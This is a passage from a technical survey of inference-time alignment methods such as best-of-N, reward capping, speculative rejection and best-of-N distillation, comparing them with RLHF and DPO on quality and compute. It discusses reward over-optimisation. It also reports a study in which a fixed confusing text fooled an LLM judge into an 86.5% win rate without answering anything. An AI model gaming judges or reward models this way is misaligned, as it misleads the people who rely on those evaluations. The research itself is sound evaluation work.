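Calibration can give a reward model a negative weight, because scores that are reliably wrong still provide information about which answers are right. In a test with multiple-choice science questions about images, the researchers paired a model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. The reward model's weight became negative when its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing.

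Adding scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified analysis, $m$ equally good scorers whose errors have correlation $\eta$ are equivalent to $m/(1 + \eta(m-1))$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, four scorers are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above two.

The GSM8K test used four small language models. One generated up to 200 answers, and all four scored them by the probability they assigned to each answer's tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over different numbers of draws. The best-of-N column gives the result for whichever scorer turned out best.

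| Model writing the answers | Ordinary answers | Best-of-N, best scorer | Equal weights | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Calibration clearly beats equal weights for the three weaker models, but its advantage over the best single scorer is only one to three points. For Gemma and Qwen2, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, so the ensemble was largely a strong model choosing among a weaker model's answers. Phi-3.5-mini's first attempt scored 81.5%, higher than any of those selections. The experiment used no preference reward models, so it doesn't show whether their mistakes differ enough for an ensemble to help.

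### Capping the reward

In guided decoding, an answer whose reward is far too high can dominate because its weight grows exponentially with its reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* limits rewards to between 0 and a cap $B$. The weighting can then raise one answer's probability relative to another's by at most a factor of $e^{B/\beta}$, which is about 20 for $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$. The paper proves that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most on the order of $B/\beta$.

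A cap alone would also hold back good answers, so the paper derives the rewards between 0 and $B$ that would serve the user best. Every answer whose original reward is above a threshold gets $B$, and every answer below it gets 0. The threshold equals the average original reward of the resulting output.

In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, using those values as rewards raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. To find the threshold for a real prompt, the method samples answers from the reference model and scores them before decoding.

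The threshold limits over-optimisation because a flawed answer that clears it gets no more reward than any other answer that does. If a third of the reference model's answers clear the threshold and 1% of all its answers are flawed, flawed answers can make up at most about 3% of the output. However, the reward model's scores still determine which answers clear the threshold.

The paper reports that its method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons with other methods on average, as judged by GPT-4. Counting ties as successes inflates that figure, because two equally good methods would each score above 50%.

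### What each remedy needs in advance

| Method | How it limits over-optimisation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic sampling | Weights rise linearly with the score | A β suited to the reward model's error and the coverage |
| Top-fraction selection | Picks at random from the top 1/M | A value for M |
| HedgeTune | Stops at the estimated peak | True scores for a sample of answers |
| Best-of-Tails | Adjusts the weights to each prompt | The maximum score, β, $K$ and a typical tail value |
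| Caution | Penalises unfamiliar answers | Typical prompts, the reward model's internal states and λ |
| SLOP | Weights several scorers | Several models and about 200 questions with known answers |
| Capped rewards | Limits how much any answer can gain | $B$, β and sample answers to each prompt |

Only HedgeTune and SLOP explicitly require true scores. The others have settings whose best values depend on how wrong the reward model is, which can't be determined from its own scores. A small set of reliable judgements is therefore useful with any of these methods. The published results aren't enough to rank the methods, because none of these papers compares them all, and most of the evidence comes from small models and questions with definite answers.

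### Can the reward be learned at all?

All of these methods start with an existing reward model. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues asked when data alone are enough to learn to select good answers. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. The learner sees prompts with several of the reference model's answers, each labelled as acceptable or not. It must then pick an acceptable answer from a new set.

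Whether this is possible depends on a number called the alignment dimension. Given $d$ pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt, there are $2^d$ ways to label one answer in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable. The class "shatters" the pairs if, for every labelling, it contains a rule that produces that labelling. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class can shatter some set of $d$ pairs.

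Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "acceptable if shorter than $L$ words". When only one of two answers is acceptable, it must be the shorter one, so the dimension is 0. The learner needs no data and can always return the shortest answer. If the class also includes rules that require more than $L$ words, the dimension is 1, because the learner has to find out whether the rule sets a maximum or a minimum length. If the class contains every possible rule and there are infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite, because the learner can't use the right answer to one prompt to answer the next.

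Hanneke and colleagues prove that selection is learnable exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. Their procedure learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates. The number of labelled examples it needs may depend on the number of candidates, so searching over more candidates may require more data to remain safe.

The binary setting suits mathematics and code better than advice or essays, where quality is a matter of degree and people disagree about it. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true rule and that, for almost every prompt, the reference model has at least some fixed probability of giving an acceptable answer. Nobody knows whether the alignment dimension of "answers that people like" is finite.

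## How inference-time methods compare with RLHF and DPO

The fourth claim is that inference-time methods produce answers as good as those from RLHF or DPO. They beat DPO in several comparisons described in previous sections, but often under conditions that favoured them.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should start from the same model, learn from the same preferences and use the same total compute. The final score should come from people, or from a test that neither method optimised.

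An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7 with quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers then raises the average score by 1.03 and the average quality by 0.7 × 1.03 = 0.72. Suppose also that DPO raises both by 0.90, and that its training, spread over all the answers the model will ever give, uses as much compute per answer as three extra draws. DPO then improves quality more for the same compute. The table changes one condition at a time.

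| Change | Gain from DPO | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Search starts from a model that is 0.30 better | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| DPO learns from poorer preference data | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Search draws 16 answers instead of four | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| The reward model that chose the answers also grades them | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Each change puts search ahead, and published comparisons contain similar ones. DiffPO's best aligner started from a stronger model than the one it corrected. The DPO runs by Quamar and colleagues used only a quarter of the training data. Most papers compare many answers drawn by search with a single answer from the trained model. DiffPO's helpfulness scores came from the same reward model that ranked its training answers. Mistakes can also favour training, for example if search has to rely on a small, weak reward model.

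Combining figures from different papers breaks several conditions for a fair comparison. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO has a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2. In the DiffPO experiments, the same model scores 52.6% with SimPO and 45.1% with best-of-4. Best-of-4 is therefore 7.5 points below SimPO in the DiffPO experiments, but would appear to be 19.2 points above it if compared with the SimPO figure from the first paper.

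### Early comparisons with human raters

Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They raised the reward in best-of-N by drawing more summaries, and in PPO by lowering β. At the same average reward, labellers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. The paper gives no figures for this finding, and the comparison doesn't show which method reaches a given reward with less compute.

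A year later, Nakano and colleagues compared the two methods more directly in WebGPT. They started from a 175-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations and used the same reward model for best-of-64 and reinforcement learning. Against the starting model, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons, as reported earlier, and the reinforcement-learning model won 58%. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement-learning model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

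They suggested several reasons for this result:

- Best-of-64 used far more compute per answer.
- Each attempt could visit different websites, and the reward model could judge what they turned up with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from the starting model and from best-of-N, so it may have been harder for best-of-N to exploit.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, while best-of-N doesn't.

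The experiment therefore met every condition except equal compute. It also shows that the starting model needs careful tuning, because adjusting the number of passes over the demonstrations and the sampling temperature closed much of the gap the researchers had first seen between that model and reinforcement learning.

### QAlign against a DPO-tuned model

Faria and Smith made a more even comparison when they tested QAlign, their Markov chain sampler, against DPO. Both methods started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model with no preference training. The DPO version was trained on 271,000 preference pairs, and QAlign's reward model was trained on the same data. Each method generated 1,024 answers per question and chose the final one by majority vote, or by word overlap on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows precise instructions. The figures are percentages.

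| Test | QAlign | DPO with a vote | Starting model with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.5 | 45.4 | 43.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 62.5 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| IFEval | 75.4 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Average | 67.1 | 65.6 | 62.3 |

QAlign has the higher average, but DPO is slightly ahead on three of the five tests. Without TruthfulQA, the averages are almost the same, at 70.9% and 70.7%. These results suggest that QAlign matched DPO, which is notable because it did so without changing the model's weights. Best-of-N, choosing from the same number of answers with the same reward model, averaged only 53.5%.

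The comparison excludes the compute used to train DPO, which favours DPO, but QAlign used its reward model on every question, while the vote over DPO's answers didn't use rewards. Faria and Smith didn't test the DPO model with a reward-weighted vote or with QAlign, and either might have beaten both systems in the table. The tests also measure correctness and instruction-following, not which of two good answers people would prefer.

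### Comparisons from 2026

In more recent tests, training has often done better than guided decoding. In Shen and colleagues' test, where ARGS scored 26.2% against DPO, two other methods also lost. Transfer-Q, which estimates each token's value with the help of an already aligned model, scored 33.4%. CARDS, which builds the answer from segments that end where the model is uncertain, scored 41.6%. Only GenARM and the researchers' own LLMdoctor reached 50%.

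*HyperAlign* (2026) compares steering and training methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training methods include DanceGRPO, a modern reinforcement learning method for image models. All scores in the table come from models of human preference.

| Method | Kind | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 20.66 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 3 |
| FreeDoM | Steering | 21.16 | 0.442 | 0.278 | 120 |
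| DyMO | Steering | 21.89 | 0.694 | 0.294 | 162 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Training | 21.01 | 0.320 | 0.260 | 3 |
| DanceGRPO | Training | 21.15 | 0.689 | 0.293 | 3 |
| HyperAlign-S | Trained network that adjusts the image model | 22.01 | 0.773 | 0.296 | 5 |

Training looks much weaker than steering if Diffusion-DPO is the only training method compared, but DanceGRPO, a newer training method, matches the steering method DyMO on two of the three scores and runs 54 times as fast. Steering's advantage over an older training method therefore doesn't show that it is better than training in general. Methods of both kinds often use these preference models as their reward, so the table doesn't show whether people would agree with the ranking.

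### Does a reward model that selects well also train well?

Using the same reward model for both methods can favour one of them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, except in a small part that has several correct answers and different scoring. The paper then checked how well the results predict a reward model's usefulness.

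Benchmark scores predicted well how reward models would perform at selecting answers. The researchers ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks, using Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate the answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average task performance.

For training, they ran PPO on the same starting model with 17 reward models. These are five of them:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
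|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with the preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column. Before PPO, the starting model scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 for selection but almost useless for training. The reward model in the fourth row was much worse at selection, but the model trained against it with PPO scored nearly as high as any, and about the same as a DPO model trained on Tülu preferences (60.3).

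Malik and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of mismatch. Training suffered when the reward model came from a different family than the model being trained, or when it had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Among the nine reward models with neither mismatch and with correctly labelled data, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. This may be because best-of-16 uses the reward model only to rank the starting model's ordinary answers, whereas PPO keeps shifting the model towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answers the reward model has rarely seen.

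A comparison using the first reward model would make PPO seem not worth the effort, while one using the fourth would make best-of-N seem weak. A fairer comparison would use the same preference data for every method and the reward model that works best for each.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences, found a much weaker link between its scores and actual performance. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two older datasets adapted to the same purpose, it was at most 0.14. These values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, and with so few models even 0.37 could easily be chance.

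### How judges and benchmarks distort the result

People often favour longer answers, and so do the models used in place of human judges. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the first three sentences of a news article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the professionally written highlights, which were shorter. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the highlights. A regression predicted that they would score 5.68 at the same length as the highlights, so length explained about four fifths of the gap.

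To correct for length in their main results on Reddit posts, they fitted a model that can be written as

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + c \log\frac{\text{length of A}}{\text{length of B}}\right)$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two systems and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the preference at equal length. If $c$ were 1.25 and A's summaries were 20% longer, a raw preference of 70% would fall to 65%. The actual correction for their largest model was about that size. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over supervised training.

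Their reward model favoured longer summaries more than people did. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.2% of the time, but the reward model did so only 66.0% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model. A judge with the same bias will count longer answers as an improvement, which favours whichever method optimises the reward more strongly.

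The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 uses a similar regression. Dubois and colleagues reported that it raised the rank correlation with people's votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Two rounds of TPO beat DPO by 17 points on the raw win rate but by less than one point after length control. The correction covers only length, so a judge's bias towards headings, lists or a confident tone can still affect the score. Style also makes it harder to keep raters blind. When Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, they removed the citations and hired new contractors who didn't know the detailed instructions.

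A shared model family is another source of bias. Malik and colleagues collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. If the same applies to judges, a judge from the reward model's family isn't fully independent of it, even if it is a different model.

Deliberate cheating can raise scores much further. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a fixed text designed to confuse the judge and submitted it as the reply to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without answering a single question. A method that searches through thousands of answers could unintentionally find milder versions of this exploit if its reward model shares the judge's weakness.

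### The main results side by side

The table covers language models only. "Compute" means the computation used per answer, excluding training. A single percentage in the results is the share of comparisons that the inference-time method won against the trained method, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Method | Trained rival | Result (method first) | Same start? | Same preference data? | Similar compute? | Independent scorer? |
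|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 (WebGPT) | Reinforcement learning | Preferred to the starting model 68% and 58% of the time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, people |
| QAlign | DPO with a vote | 67.1% and 65.6% average accuracy | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes, mostly known answers |
| TPO, 2 rounds of 5 | DPO | 33.0% and 32.3% on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, judge model |
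| Best-of-Nash | DPO | About equal on summaries | Yes | No | No | Yes, judge model |
| ARGS | DPO | 26.2% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, judge model |
| CARDS | DPO | 41.6% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, judge model |
| GenARM | DPO | 52.3% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, judge model |
| LLMdoctor | DPO | 61.0% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, judge model |
| Blockwise search | DPO | 84.3% and 70.9% against Llama-405B, on harmlessness | Yes | No | No | Yes, judge model |
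| DiffPO, 9B aligner | DPO | 49.7% and 29.8% on AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | No | No | No | Yes, judge model |

The two largest leads, for DiffPO and blockwise search, come from comparisons that broke at least two conditions. Where the starting model and preferences matched, ARGS clearly lost, LLMdoctor clearly won, and QAlign, TPO and GenARM roughly tied with DPO. Good inference-time methods can therefore match DPO on these tests, usually by using more compute per answer. There is less evidence that they match well-tuned reinforcement learning, because most of these papers used DPO as the baseline. PARGS matched PPO on summaries, but only according to a reward model's scores.

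### Combining training with search

The blockwise-search figures come from experiments in which Quamar and colleagues used the public Tülu 3 models instead of their own short DPO runs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each system's answers to those of Llama-405B, a far larger model.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Best-of-30 | Blockwise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 64.6 | 57.1 | 84.3 |
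| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 70.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 |

Search improved the DPO model a lot, but once search was in use, DPO training added almost nothing. WebGPT had shown the same pattern. People slightly preferred the reinforcement-learning model when each system gave a single answer, but adding reinforcement learning to best-of-N helped little. Nakano and colleagues suggested this was partly because both methods exploited the same reward model.

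The best-of-30 column is odd because best-of-30 beat the SFT model's ordinary answers 69.3% of the time in direct comparisons on the same dataset, but had a lower win rate against Llama-405B than those answers did. This may partly be chance, since there were about 300 prompts. The judge's preferences could also be inconsistent, in which case the ranking of two methods depends on the opponent.

The loss of variety after training can also cancel the benefit of search. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each question, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one sample. With four samples and a perfect checker, the first scores 94% and the second still scores 50%. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, argue that standard training causes this kind of problem because it optimises single answers. They derive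 training losses that optimise the result of a chosen inference strategy, such as selection or voting, and report substantially larger gains from extra samples than with standard training.

### What the comparisons seldom measure

None of the comparisons in the summary table after WebGPT used human raters. Most used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems.

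Few studies measure variety, and those that do usually measure it crudely. Quamar and colleagues measured the share of distinct two-word sequences in one model's answers. On harmful questions, the share was 0.74 for ordinary answers, 0.77 for best-of-30 and 0.70 for front-loaded blockwise search. A low share means repetitive text, but the measure doesn't show whether a user who asks for ten story ideas would get ten different ones.

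Long conversations get even less attention, and MT-Bench covers only two turns. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn may not produce the best conversation. A clarifying question can score badly as a reply but lead to a much better answer later, and a reward model given only the current turn can't account for that.

WebGPT is the only agent in the table, since each of its 64 candidates was a complete browsing session. Repeating a session did little harm because the model could only send search queries and follow links. An agent that sends emails or books flights can't carry out a task 64 times and keep the best attempt. It would have to search over plans or in a simulation, and the reward model would have to predict the consequences of actions not yet taken. A model trained with RLHF can act without search, but the results above don't show how well its preferences persist over many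 steps.

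## What each approach costs, and moving inference-time gains into the weights

The last of the five claims is that the cost is acceptable. Training is a one-off cost, while inference-time work adds a cost to every query, so which is cheaper depends on the number of queries.

### When training pays for itself

The two totals are equal after

$$\text{break-even number of queries} = \frac{\text{computation for training}}{\text{extra computation per query}}$$

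Li and colleagues estimate that training the 70-billion-parameter DPO model they compared with TPO took 72,840 PFLOPs for 64,000 examples (one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations), and that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query. They stress how small the per-query figure is relative to the training figure, putting it below 0.01%, though it works out to 0.013%. But TPO's total compute matches that of the DPO training after only about 7,800 queries.

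The exact number is slightly higher, because the DPO model also uses compute to generate an answer. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 2,048 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model take about 0.3 PFLOPs. TPO therefore uses 9.0 PFLOPs more per query, and DPO training takes less total compute after about 8,100 queries. A service with a million queries a day reaches that number in 12 minutes, while someone who asks 20 questions a day needs more than a year.

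Li and colleagues' estimates are rough. Both assume texts of the maximum allowed length, and the training estimate doesn't appear to include sampling and scoring the answers that DPO learned from. Five 500-token answers to each of 64,000 prompts would add about 22,000 PFLOPs and move the break-even point to about 10,600 queries. Even if training took ten times the published figure, the break-even point would be about 81,000 queries.

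Best-of-16 on the same model would generate 15 extra answers per query, using 4.3 PFLOPs, plus about 0.5 PFLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to score all 16. It would break even at about 15,000 queries. The comparison only makes sense if both options give answers of similar quality, as TPO and DPO did on the length-controlled win rate.

### Waiting time, memory and access

Best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel, so with enough hardware the user waits about as long as for one answer. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit 120 candidates on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Generating 480 took four GPUs, or would have taken four times as long on one. Extra hardware can't shorten TPO's wait in the same way, because each step depends on the one before. A first draft and two rounds of revision take seven generations, one after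 another.

At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up another 16. Each unfinished candidate also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, which grows with every token and limits how many candidates fit on a GPU.

Without RLHF, someone still has to collect comparisons and train a reward model. That model then has to run on every candidate for every query, whereas RLHF needs it only during training.

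The table groups methods from earlier sections by the access they need to the answering model. Only the methods in the first row work with any API, and those in the second need an API that can continue a partly written answer.

| Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished answers | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N, TPO, Aligner, DiffPO |
| Continuations of a partial answer | QAlign, blockwise search |
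| Next-token probabilities | ARGS, GenARM, LLMdoctor, GGRO |
| Internal states or gradients | AISP, Simple Energy Adaptation |
| Permission to change the weights | RLHF, DPO |

### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-N spends most of its computation on answers that it throws away. Speculative rejection, the method that Sun and colleagues introduce, stops many of them early:

1. Start far more answers than the GPU could finish, perhaps several thousand.
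2. When the memory is nearly full, score every unfinished answer with the reward model.
3. Drop the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half, and continue the rest.
4. Repeat whenever the memory fills up, and return the finished answer with the highest score.

In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 1,000 answers to a prompt, and researchers scored each one on its first 256 tokens. Dropping every answer that then scored below the eventual winner would have saved about 85% of the tokens without changing the result. That threshold isn't available during generation, so the real algorithm sometimes drops an answer that would have won. The risk is greatest for answers with unpromising openings, since reward models often score fragments inaccurately.

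Speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, with similar waiting times. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) against best-of-120, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.8 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 76.3 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
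| Speculative rejection | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.8 |

Speculative rejection lost a few points on Mistral-7B. Its 20-point lead over best-of-3,840 on Llama-3-8B is odd for a method that approximates best-of-N, and differences between the two implementations may have contributed. Those differences certainly affect the speed comparison, because best-of-N ran on a standard software library while speculative rejection used its own optimised code. When Sun and colleagues used the model's own probabilities as the score, speculative rejection was 12 to 77 times faster than best-of-3,840, and they attribute part of the highest figure to inefficient code in the standard library. The savings in reward were also smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because its answers are short and the method has fewer chances to drop any.

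Guided decoding allows a related saving. ARGS calls the reward model once for every candidate token, whereas FaRMA, the faster design by Rashid and colleagues, scores all candidates for the next token in one call.

### Drafting with a small model

A large model can check a text much faster than it can write one, because it computes the probabilities of all the tokens in one pass. Two methods use this to let a small model do most of the writing.

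Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply it to soft best-of-N, one reasoning step at a time. The small model $\pi_S$ drafts $n$ versions of the next step. Each gets an adjusted reward,

$$\tilde r = r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

and the method picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. The second term corrects for the fact that the small model wrote the drafts. If the chosen draft has an adjusted reward below 0.5, the method discards it, and the large model writes $n$ versions of its own.

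The experiments used β = 0.05. A step with a reward of 0.9 that is $e^{10}$ times less likely under the large model has an adjusted reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the method rejects it. This helps if the step is wrong, but Geuter and colleagues show that the method also rejects correct steps that the large model would have worded differently.

With 16 drafts and Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, the method completed 51% more steps per second than soft best-of-16 on the larger model, with a relative loss in accuracy of about 3%. It needed somewhat more steps per problem, which offset part of the gain, so the reduction in total time works out to between 17% and 28% across the four settings tested. The 7-billion-parameter reward model took a considerable share of the remaining time, and using a small drafting model does not reduce the time spent on scoring.

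The method's drafting stage provably approaches the target distribution as $n$ grows. For β = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, however, the theorem guarantees a KL divergence below 1 only with more than $10^{17}$ drafts, even if the two models are identical. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results, which all come from mathematics and science questions with a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps.

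*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model from inference. It builds on ordinary speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts each with probability $\min(1, \pi_{\text{large}}/\pi_{\text{draft}})$. After a rejection, ordinary speculative sampling draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. Training the small model on preferences would therefore leave the output distribution unchanged and lead to more rejections. With one pair of models, such training cut the share of accepted tokens from 33% to 8%.

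Their method, SSS, therefore trains the draft model with DPO but leaves the *untrained* draft model in the acceptance rule. Suppose there are two possible tokens:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Draft model before DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draft model after DPO | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Large model with the same preference shift | 0.973 | 0.027 |
| SSS | 0.96 | 0.04 |

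DPO multiplied the first token's probability by 1.6 and the second's by 0.4. Applying those factors to the large model and rescaling gives the fourth row. SSS always accepts the first token, accepts the second with probability 0.10/0.50 = 0.2, and replaces a rejected second token with the first. The result is close to the fourth row but doesn't match it. The proof that SSS reaches RLHF's target assumes that the preference shift needs no rescaling, which isn't true in general, and that DPO brought the small model exactly to its own target.

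The next table shows results on HH-RLHF prompts, with answers of up to 128 tokens. A separate reward model scored the answers. Best-of-N used ten draws for Llama and five for the OPT models.

| Large model | Reward: plain | Ordinary speculative | Best-of-N | SSS | Seconds: plain | Best-of-N | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63 | 5.74 | 6.37 | 6.14 | 6.5 | 58.0 | 10.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21 | 2.00 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 5.5 | 22.7 | 7.8 |
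| OPT-13B | 3.13 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 4.06 | 9.5 | 69.4 | 13.6 |

SSS was 2.9 to 5.4 times as fast as best-of-N. The rewards are harder to trust, because ordinary speculative sampling and plain sampling should produce the same distribution of answers, yet their scores differ by up to 1.2 points, more than any gap between SSS and best-of-N. The experiment was run only once, and best-of-N was limited to reward models as small as the draft models. SSS was still 40% to 65% slower than plain sampling from the large model. If the large model had been trained with DPO, it would have answered at the speed of plain sampling.

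### Distilling best-of-N into the weights

Another way to cut the cost per query is to train the model to write, in one attempt, what best-of-N would have selected. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, call this best-of-N distillation. If $\pi_{\text{BoN}}$ is the distribution of best-of-N's answers, they minimise

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BoN}})$$

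The first term is large if the model rarely writes answers that best-of-N often returns, and minimising it amounts to fine-tuning on best-of-N's winners. The second is large if the model often writes answers that best-of-N rarely returns, and minimising it is reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward described in the section on best-of-N. In a test on news summaries with N = 8, weighting the terms equally reduced both, while using either term alone did less to reduce the other.

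A large N makes distillation expensive, since every training example takes N draws. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating a small step. Taking the best of two answers that are each already the best of two gives the best of four, so ten rounds of best-of-2 correspond to best-of-1,024. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, works as follows for each prompt:

1. Draw one answer from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated copy of it.
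2. Train the model to imitate the better of the two anchor answers.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise, and apply a reinforcement learning update.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small way towards the model's, 2% in the main experiments.

The number 16 calibrates the reward so that an answer of median quality gets, on average, the reward the exact method would use, which is the logarithm of the answer's rank. A median answer has rank 0.5 and loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ log 16 = log 0.5.

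On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four values of β. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to choose β or N in advance, as the reward keeps rising. But the effective N also keeps rising, and the reward model's influence rises with it, so someone still has to decide when to stop. In the three-answer example, six rounds of exact best-of-2 raise the probability of C from 5% to 96%, which is good only if C deserves its score.

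Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, work out where the repetition leads. They prove that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game between two models, in which the payoff is the logarithm of a win rate. Replacing the logarithm with the win rate itself gives almost the same solution when β is small and is easier to compute. The model they look for satisfies

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \pi^\dagger) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

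so no other model can do better against it once the KL penalty is included. This is the game from Nash learning, with a fixed pull towards the reference model. WIND, their training method, needs only two answers per prompt for each update. It fits the model to the outcomes of single comparisons, and the fit averages them into a win rate.

The table shows results after three rounds of training, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SPPO is an earlier method based on a similar game, and the J-BOND column is for Yang and colleagues' own variant.

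| Test | SPPO | J-BOND | WIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.9 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.9 | 77.4 | 79.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of ten) | 7.91 | 7.78 | 8.20 |

Generating training data also took less time with WIND. The quality differences are small, and none of these tests includes best-of-N at inference, so they don't show how much of its benefit the distilled model retains.

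Distillation works for guided diffusion models too. The guided sampler acts as the teacher, and the training objective adds up the KL divergence between its denoising step and the new model's at each noise level. If both steps are normal distributions with variance $\sigma^2$, this divergence is simply

$$\frac{\|\mu_{\text{guided}} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

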